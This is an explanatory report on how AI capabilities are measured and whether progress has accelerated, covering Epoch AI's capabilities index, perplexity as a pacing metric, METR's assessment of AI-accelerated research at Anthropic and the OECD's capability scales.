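MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, lasted longer, separating the best models for about four years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces its scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, when the test came out, to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Guessing would get 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't get much above 93%. Since 2024 frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and companies have mostly stopped reporting the result.

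A test is informative only about models that get some questions right and some wrong, so it can't cover a much longer period while models improve this fast. MMLU is not very informative about GPT-2, which scored 32.4%, or about any leading model since 2024. FrontierMath is not very informative about models before 2025, because almost every one scored close to zero.

### The formula behind the index

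*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. It resembles the item response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, except that a whole benchmark counts as one item. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI value), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as models improve.

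WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, which sets coloured-grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs only about 13. Since late 2024 the best models have gained about 14 points a year. At that rate they would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and 11 months on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, but it stays useful for less time.

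Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. The method does not use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't build in a rising trend. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects. Each published value comes with a 90% interval.

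### Comparing two models that share no test

Suppose an old model, A, took only an old test, and a new model, B, took only a new one. A third model, C, took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both tests have a slope of 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives

$$C_m - D_b = 10 \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| C | 80% | 30% |
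| B | – | 60% |

On the old test, A is level with the difficulty and C is 13.9 points above it, so C is 13.9 points better than A. On the new test, C is 8.5 points below the difficulty and B is 4.1 above it, so B is 12.5 points better than C, allowing for rounding. B is therefore about 26 points better than A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 93% for B on the old test and about 10% for A on the new one.

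The comparison between A and B depends on C's scores. If C had scored 40% on the new test instead of 30%, the gap between A and B would be 22 points instead of 26. One linking model is also not enough to estimate the slopes, which the example assumed. Epoch AI therefore needs results from many models on overlapping sets of tests, but old models have often not been run on the new ones.

### What one point means

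The formula determines only differences between models, so Epoch AI had to choose a zero and a unit. It did this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between them. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the capability of 80, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

A lead of three points has different effects on different tests. Where one model scores 50%, a model three points better should score about 65% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, but only 56% on one as shallow as WeirdML. When Epoch AI launched the index in 2025, it roughly equated five points with one doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. At 14 points a year, a gain of five points takes about 130 days, almost the same as the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated in January 2026.

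This explains why the two best-known charts of AI progress look so different. The best ECI scores rise in a nearly straight line, while time horizons in minutes rise faster and faster. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to the same number of ECI points, both charts can show the same progress.

### The leading models in autumn 2026

Mantell and Stewart reported these values on 23 October 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra:

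| Model | Company | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 157 |

The top five models are too close to rank reliably. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly seven points wide, or about six months of progress at the recent rate, while only three points separate the top five. The nine-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to attribute to noise.

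Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160, and less well on other tests. The mathematics and software scores use subsets of the tests in the general index, and a model needs at least two usable results in a field to get a score for it. The cybersecurity score adds tests that the general index leaves out.

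A single score hides differences between fields, and a model that excels in a narrow field can get a low general score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four and adds human test-takers. Some tests are easy for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. The problem is smaller when the index compares only language models, because the same tests tend to be hard for each of them.

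### Why published values change

Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models or test results, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. This may be why Epoch AI has listed Claude Fable 5.1 at both 164 and 166.

The anchors can cause such a change on their own. Suppose that, before scaling, the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.0, GPT-5 at 3.0 and a newer model at 4.6. The newer model's published value is

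$$130 + 20 \times \frac{4.6 - 1.0}{3.0 - 1.0} = 166$$

If new results then raise GPT-5 from 3.0 to 3.1, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but the newer model drops to 164.3. The further a model is above GPT-5, the more a change in an anchor moves its score. Readers should therefore compare values from the same version of the index.

The index also depends on which scores are included. Companies may publish only their models' best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. These additional scores don't help when developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

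### An order without true distances?

The index can show that one model is better than another, but in *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that it can show how much better. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this linearity follows from the formula Epoch AI chose, and that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

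If a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 88% and then to 99%, the second step is 1.3 times as large as the first under the logistic formula. If the formula used the normal distribution's bell curve instead, the same test results would give two steps of about the same size.

Lewis considers this a fairly small problem in practice, because the choice of curve changes the details more than the overall picture. The values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. He is more worried that tests and models change together, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If real progress slowed while each generation of tests was steeper and magnified smaller differences, the formula could in principle detect the change in slope, but only if every test follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted. Without that assumption, the scores show only the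 order of the models.

A scale could have real units if researchers could assemble tests with equal slopes. A point would then always multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by the same amount. But the scale would measure only how well models answer test questions, which is narrower than measuring their ability. Doubling a model's odds of answering a mathematics question correctly would not mean that its mathematical ability had doubled.

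Time horizons have a natural unit and a true zero, but Lewis shows that treating them as a direct measure of capability gives an odd result. METR's revised estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The most hopeful reply comes from the history of temperature measurement, which Lewis himself discusses. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, and nobody had an independent standard. Scientists improved the instruments and the theory together until they had a scale that did not depend on any one liquid. AI researchers might do the same, and they can test models far more often than psychologists can test people. Lewis doubts this will happen soon,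 because thermometers at least roughly agreed with each other and had fixed points such as the freezing point of water, whereas AI measures differ in the basic shape of their curves.

Many practical questions can be answered without true distances, though. To say that open-weight models are four months behind, a researcher only has to know which closed model they now match and when it came out. The objection is much more serious for claims that progress has doubled in speed or that one release was a bigger leap than another.

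### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a measure that avoids choosing tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare how well their models predict text after pre-training. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss, or log-perplexity, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

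Du and colleagues compared this same loss with test scores. A lower loss is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the results. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

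| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The differences are averaged over all tokens, so a tiny average difference can hide larger ones on particular tokens. Most of the code in a program is easy to predict, but predicting a few hard tokens may depend on understanding what the program is for.

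Pachocki suggested that companies use the measure to pace development. According to Kaplan's (2026) summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Loss doesn't saturate as exams do, and it often changes smoothly while test scores jump. It also reflects improvements in method that a limit on training compute would miss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure to track and to set limits around.

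Comparing models from different companies is harder because each company splits text into tokens differently, which changes the loss even if the predictions are equally good. If a model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 per token. If another company's software treats both as one token, an equally good model gives that token a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its loss is 1.39 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

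A model's loss is also not enough to determine what the model can do. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Lewis's objection applies here too, because the exact unit of loss measures prediction rather than ability.

### A break in one trend

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, published by METR on 24 November 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

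The exact ratio is uncertain, because other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology news site. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's test text was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI may also not have corrected for the new way of splitting text it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. The timing means this could make the earlier years look too flat, but it can't explain a steep fall two years later.

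A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, give this some support. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect that pattern if OpenAI had stalled and Anthropic had not. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

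Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) shows scores starting to rise faster in early 2026. One might expect such a change if models had suddenly become much better at prediction. Kinniment and colleagues describe the MCI's method in their November update on METR's measurements.

On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible reason, which Techkoll reports. A model's test score depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens to work through a problem. Perplexity measures only the first, while both indices let models write at length before they answer. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the models learned to reason and their scores rose. Better prediction may have contributed more of the gains in 2026.

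This explains how scores could rise while loss stayed flat, but it explains less fully why the trend didn't break. For scores to keep rising steadily, gains from reasoning would have had to slow at about the time gains from prediction sped up, or better prediction would have to add little to test scores. The researchers present their account as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports.

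### Would a limit on perplexity slow progress?

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, since large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and other measures with almost no change in loss. Loss is also easy to game, because a company could leave the kind of text used to measure it out of pre-training, then teach the model that material later. Finally, a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

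Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of the first gap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, newer ones have higher ECI scores. Their scores rise 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. If the same were true of closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The cap could slow progress by less than that because, as Kaplan fears, companies would put more effort into everything else.

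These objections count against limits based on loss alone, but the limits OpenAI's Pachocki proposed would also use other measurements. Kaplan says Anthropic is eager to work on shared measurements. The two companies agree that a limit needs a measure of capability, but they disagree about how much weight to give loss in that measure.

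## Has the pace quickened, and why?

AI progress sped up in 2024 on most measures that researchers can follow over several years. Progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up separately since October 2025, but outsiders can't fully check this because the company withheld much of the evidence. Reasoning models explain the 2024 speedup fairly well. Researchers disagree about how much of Anthropic's later speedup comes from AI doing AI research.

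### Three measures out of four

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2's machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant pace. The second used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and the third was a single line that could bend once. The other five could curve upward, and the most extreme of them reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons, so even a straight line means exponential growth on that measure.

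A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model at a time to the fitted data, until the data ran out.

The pair of trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 ECI points a year and other models gain 6. At 6 points a year, the rise from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have taken more than four years instead of 21 months.

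Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether progress was still speeding up in 2026.

Time horizons may exaggerate the best models' progress between 2023 and early 2025. In that period their horizons passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. But the best horizon then grew even faster, twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with seventeenfold in the two years before it. The ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, also shows a break.

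### Do the gains stop at checkable tasks?

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Software can't as easily check whether a business plan is sound or an essay is persuasive, so Epoch AI warns that progress on such work may not have sped up as much.

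WeirdML complicates this explanation, because software scores it too. Progress may speed up only on tasks that are checkable and also resemble what developers train on. Lower scores on METR's messy and open-ended tasks don't prove slower improvement, since agents improved on the messy ones at a similar rate. Few tests of other kinds of work cover enough years to show whether progress on them has sped up.

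Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This combined growth rate can rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises.

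### A plateau that did not arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $d$ is a model's release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling that horizons approach, and the two $\delta$ values set the curve's steepness and position. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025 and flattened after that. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

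That comparison favours the S-curve because it has an extra parameter and because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, which is also how they compared the curves. METR instead minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the total squared error, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds only 4, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not rigorous and that they had no unseen data for testing. METR avoids S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

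The S-curve can now be tested against later models. A curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, so if it turned in June 2025, when the best horizon was about two hours, the ceiling should be about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week that autumn. METR changed its tasks in between, but the January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, too little to explain the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that the next model released after the analysis was already well above the curve.

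The ECI shows no plateau either. OpenAI's o3-pro, released four days after the supposed turning point, scored 147.5. A year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, 15 points higher.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate forecast, which multiplies one S-curve for an AI model's basic ability by another for reasoning. Its turning points are in November 2024 and June 2026, and it stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 before levelling off. This forecast has also proved too low. Extending the original seven-month doubling from o3 gives a horizon of about ten hours for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Astra's horizon was roughly four times that, so progress outpaced even the exponential that Ge and colleagues considered too optimistic.

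It is still true, as the paper argues, that a series of S-curves, each from a new technique, can look like one exponential, and that growth will slow if new techniques stop arriving. This is a weaker claim than the one in the title of the paper's conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Astral Codex Ten suggests expecting a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. In a simple version of this rule, a trend that has lasted $T$ years has a $T/(T+t)$ probability of lasting at least $t$ more. Counting from 2019 gives $T = 7$ and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. Counting from the first reasoning models raises that chance to about 50%. The rule is a fair answer to someone who assumes that a plateau is due now, but its results depend too much on the starting date to be a useful forecast.

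### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

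The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

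According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the debate.

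In an earlier disclosure, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, without the redactions, included a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

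The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A larger model or a late start?

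Part of the rise in Anthropic's scores may come from Mythos, a family of larger models it introduced in April 2026. A larger model can raise scores once without changing how fast they rise afterwards.

Suppose a company's score used to rise 14 points a year and then rises 27 in one year. Its pace may have nearly doubled, or 5 of those points may be a one-time gain from a larger model and the other 22 the result of faster progress. Today's score is the same either way, but in the second case the expected gain over the next year is 22 points instead of 27.

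dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, redrew METR's chart in this way. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. METR's published case counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise argues that the public models could fit a single step at Mythos with no change in pace, but that the unreleased models METR included rule this out.

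Anthropic's speedup on Epoch AI's public scores is greater when the larger Mythos family is included. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the rate was 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. Both ratios are imprecise because the scores have margins of error of about three points either way. Opus 5 may also have benefited indirectly from the Mythos family, through distillation from one of its models.

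*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, gives a different explanation. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may have got large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning to work a year later than OpenAI did. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, months before its scores sped up, so this explanation holds only if the larger-scale training came well after that first model.

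### Weighing the causes

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Training compute still contributes to progress, but METR found that its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change in pace.

Reinforcement learning and inference compute are the best candidates to explain the 2024 acceleration, but their effects are hard to separate because developers expanded reinforcement learning, trained models to reason in writing and used more inference compute within the same few months. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offer a partial test by measuring models that answer without written reasoning. These models' time horizons have doubled roughly once a year. Ordinary horizons double about 2.8 times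 a year at METR's January rate of one doubling every 131 days, so most of that growth seems to depend on written reasoning. The comparison is rough, because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly without it.

Some of these gains can't continue in the same way. If reinforcement learning rises from 10% of training compute to 40%, its share has doubled twice and can double only once more. dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again. Further growth would then have to come from more total compute or better methods.

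Better pre-training may also have contributed in 2026, when pre-training loss seemed to fall faster at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

AI doing AI research is a poor explanation for the 2024 acceleration, since agents were too weak then to help much. METR thinks other factors also influenced the change in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders have to judge from indirect evidence.

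Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR used one standard economic formula to estimate that eightfold coding output would multiply total research output by about 2.8 ($8^{0.5}$) if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. This assumes that the extra code is as good as the old code and that AI helps with nothing else. Participants in a METR survey reported smaller gains, with a median of 1.4 to 2 times the value of work, and METR saw reasons to suspect that even these were too high.

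### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its training methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If each used to provide half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the pace of progress requires methods to provide 1.5 units instead of 0.5, which means improving three times as fast. If methods used to provide two-thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

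Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$ matter equally, so that methods improve in proportion to $\sqrt{L \times E}$. If AI adds labour but not experiment compute, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step is that good ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, doing so today takes about ten times the labour. That is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would add less, because they would get in each other's way.

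The calculation before the last step fits in one formula. Let $m$ be the speed-up in overall progress, $s$ the share of past progress that came from better methods, and $\lambda$ the weight of labour in research:

$$\text{labour speed-up} = \left(1 + \frac{m-1}{s}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Assumption | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|
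| Progress doubled, methods provide half, labour weight 0.5 | 9 |
| Methods provide two-thirds | 6.3 |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 6.8 |
| Progress 1.4 times as fast | 3.2 |
| Progress 1.3 times as fast | 2.6 |
| Progress 3 times as fast | 25 |
| Labour weight 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Labour weight 0.3 | 39 |

The tenfold figure depends mostly on the doubling and the weight given to labour. METR's range for the speed-up in progress, 1.3 to 3, gives figures from under three to 25. Cotra calls the equal weighting a very simple model and the tenfold figure very uncertain. The argument also assumes that a doubled rate on AECI means doubled growth in the underlying capability, and Lewis doubts that such an index can support that kind of claim.

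Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, but these reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which responds to an earlier Anthropic claim, argues that the company's staff survey mostly captures impressions and doesn't correspond to any clear measure of output.

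The code figures give a lower estimate. If the weights are equal and methods provided half of past progress, a 2.8-fold labour speed-up would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range. Both estimates could be right, because the code figures are several months older and leave out any help AI gives with planning experiments or interpreting results.

Cotra points out that if each gain in capability speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI's contribution would have to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

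## How do organisations grade the maturity of AI capabilities?

Organisations grade AI capabilities in two main ways. Public bodies and researchers usually describe a series of levels and judge which level AI has reached. AI companies set thresholds and promise stronger safeguards once a model may have crossed a threshold. The same model can get very different grades because the schemes compare it with different groups of people and set different standards for how reliable an ability has to be.

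### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They compare AI with human abilities in nine domains, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search. A system at level 5 would match every aspect of the human ability.

The OECD worked on the scales for five years with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the best systems of November 2024.

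| Domain | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Logic-based planning programs |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | The best computer-vision systems |
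| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

No single system earned all these ratings. Language models were at level 2 in creativity and only level 1 in problem solving, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*.

Every rating is 2 or 3 partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put the steps AI had already taken at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, so the state of the art was bound to fall near the middle. A 3 in vision therefore doesn't mean that AI is closer to human ability in vision than in a domain rated 2.

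The quality of the evidence also varies. For vision, the experts rated 120 applications from a database of more than 600. They placed about half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills, drawing on published research, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o. Creativity and social interaction have few good tests, and for these the experts relied much more on their own judgement.

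### How much of a level is enough?

According to the OECD's overview, a system moves up a level when it consistently and reliably shows "most aspects" of the next one. But the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says a rating means that AI can do all aspects of a level, though any one system may lack some of them.

GPT-4o's language rating depends on this difference. The experts found that it reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn from new experience, but had most of the other features of level 3. Under the stricter rule, it would have stayed at level 2.

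Raters could also disagree about what the levels require. On the knowledge scale, the problem of made-up facts remains unsolved until level 5, yet the metacognition scale requires a system to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD acknowledges both problems and calls the indicators a beta version.

The ratings are also old. They include an early version of o1 but not o3 or DeepSeek-R1. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, but its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* from that year still described the indicators as a beta version and listed updating them as a priority. In May 2026 the OECD published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses the indicators to estimate how close AI is to the abilities each occupation requires. In June the project's page, *Artificial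 Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented this measure but no revised ratings.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

The ratings of GPT-6 Astra below are illustrative and do not come from the OECD. They are based on applying the OECD's published level descriptions to test results from 2026, using the "most aspects" rule.

| Scale | Language models, November 2024 | GPT-6 Astra, illustrative |
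|---|---|---|
| Vision | Not rated separately | 3 |
| Problem solving | 1 | 3 |
| Language | 3 | 3 or 4 |

A level 4 vision system handles many kinds of image, improves through feedback and performs close to human level on the tasks it does. GPT-6 Astra handles a wide range of images, but it scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where people scored 93.1%, and 27.5% on counting questions that ordinary adults had answered correctly. Both tests are weighted towards questions that models find hard, but gaps this large are still difficult to describe as close to human level.

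Level 3 in problem solving covers problems in everyday language, such as the word problems in school exams, and questions about ethics or people's intentions. The OECD's experts had kept language models at level 1 because they were brittle. That rating is hard to defend for a model that solved 49 of 50 research calculations in physics, although there is less evidence on social questions. At level 4, a system has to work out for itself which problems in a complicated social setting need solving. Chandra and colleagues found that agents were poor at choosing worthwhile questions even in physics.

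The problem-solving scale puts little weight on difficulty. Its level 2 covers mathematical problems "described using conventional domain abstractions", which include the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of that hypothesis, unproven since 1859, would therefore count as evidence for level 2, while helping two colleagues settle a quarrel could be evidence for level 4.

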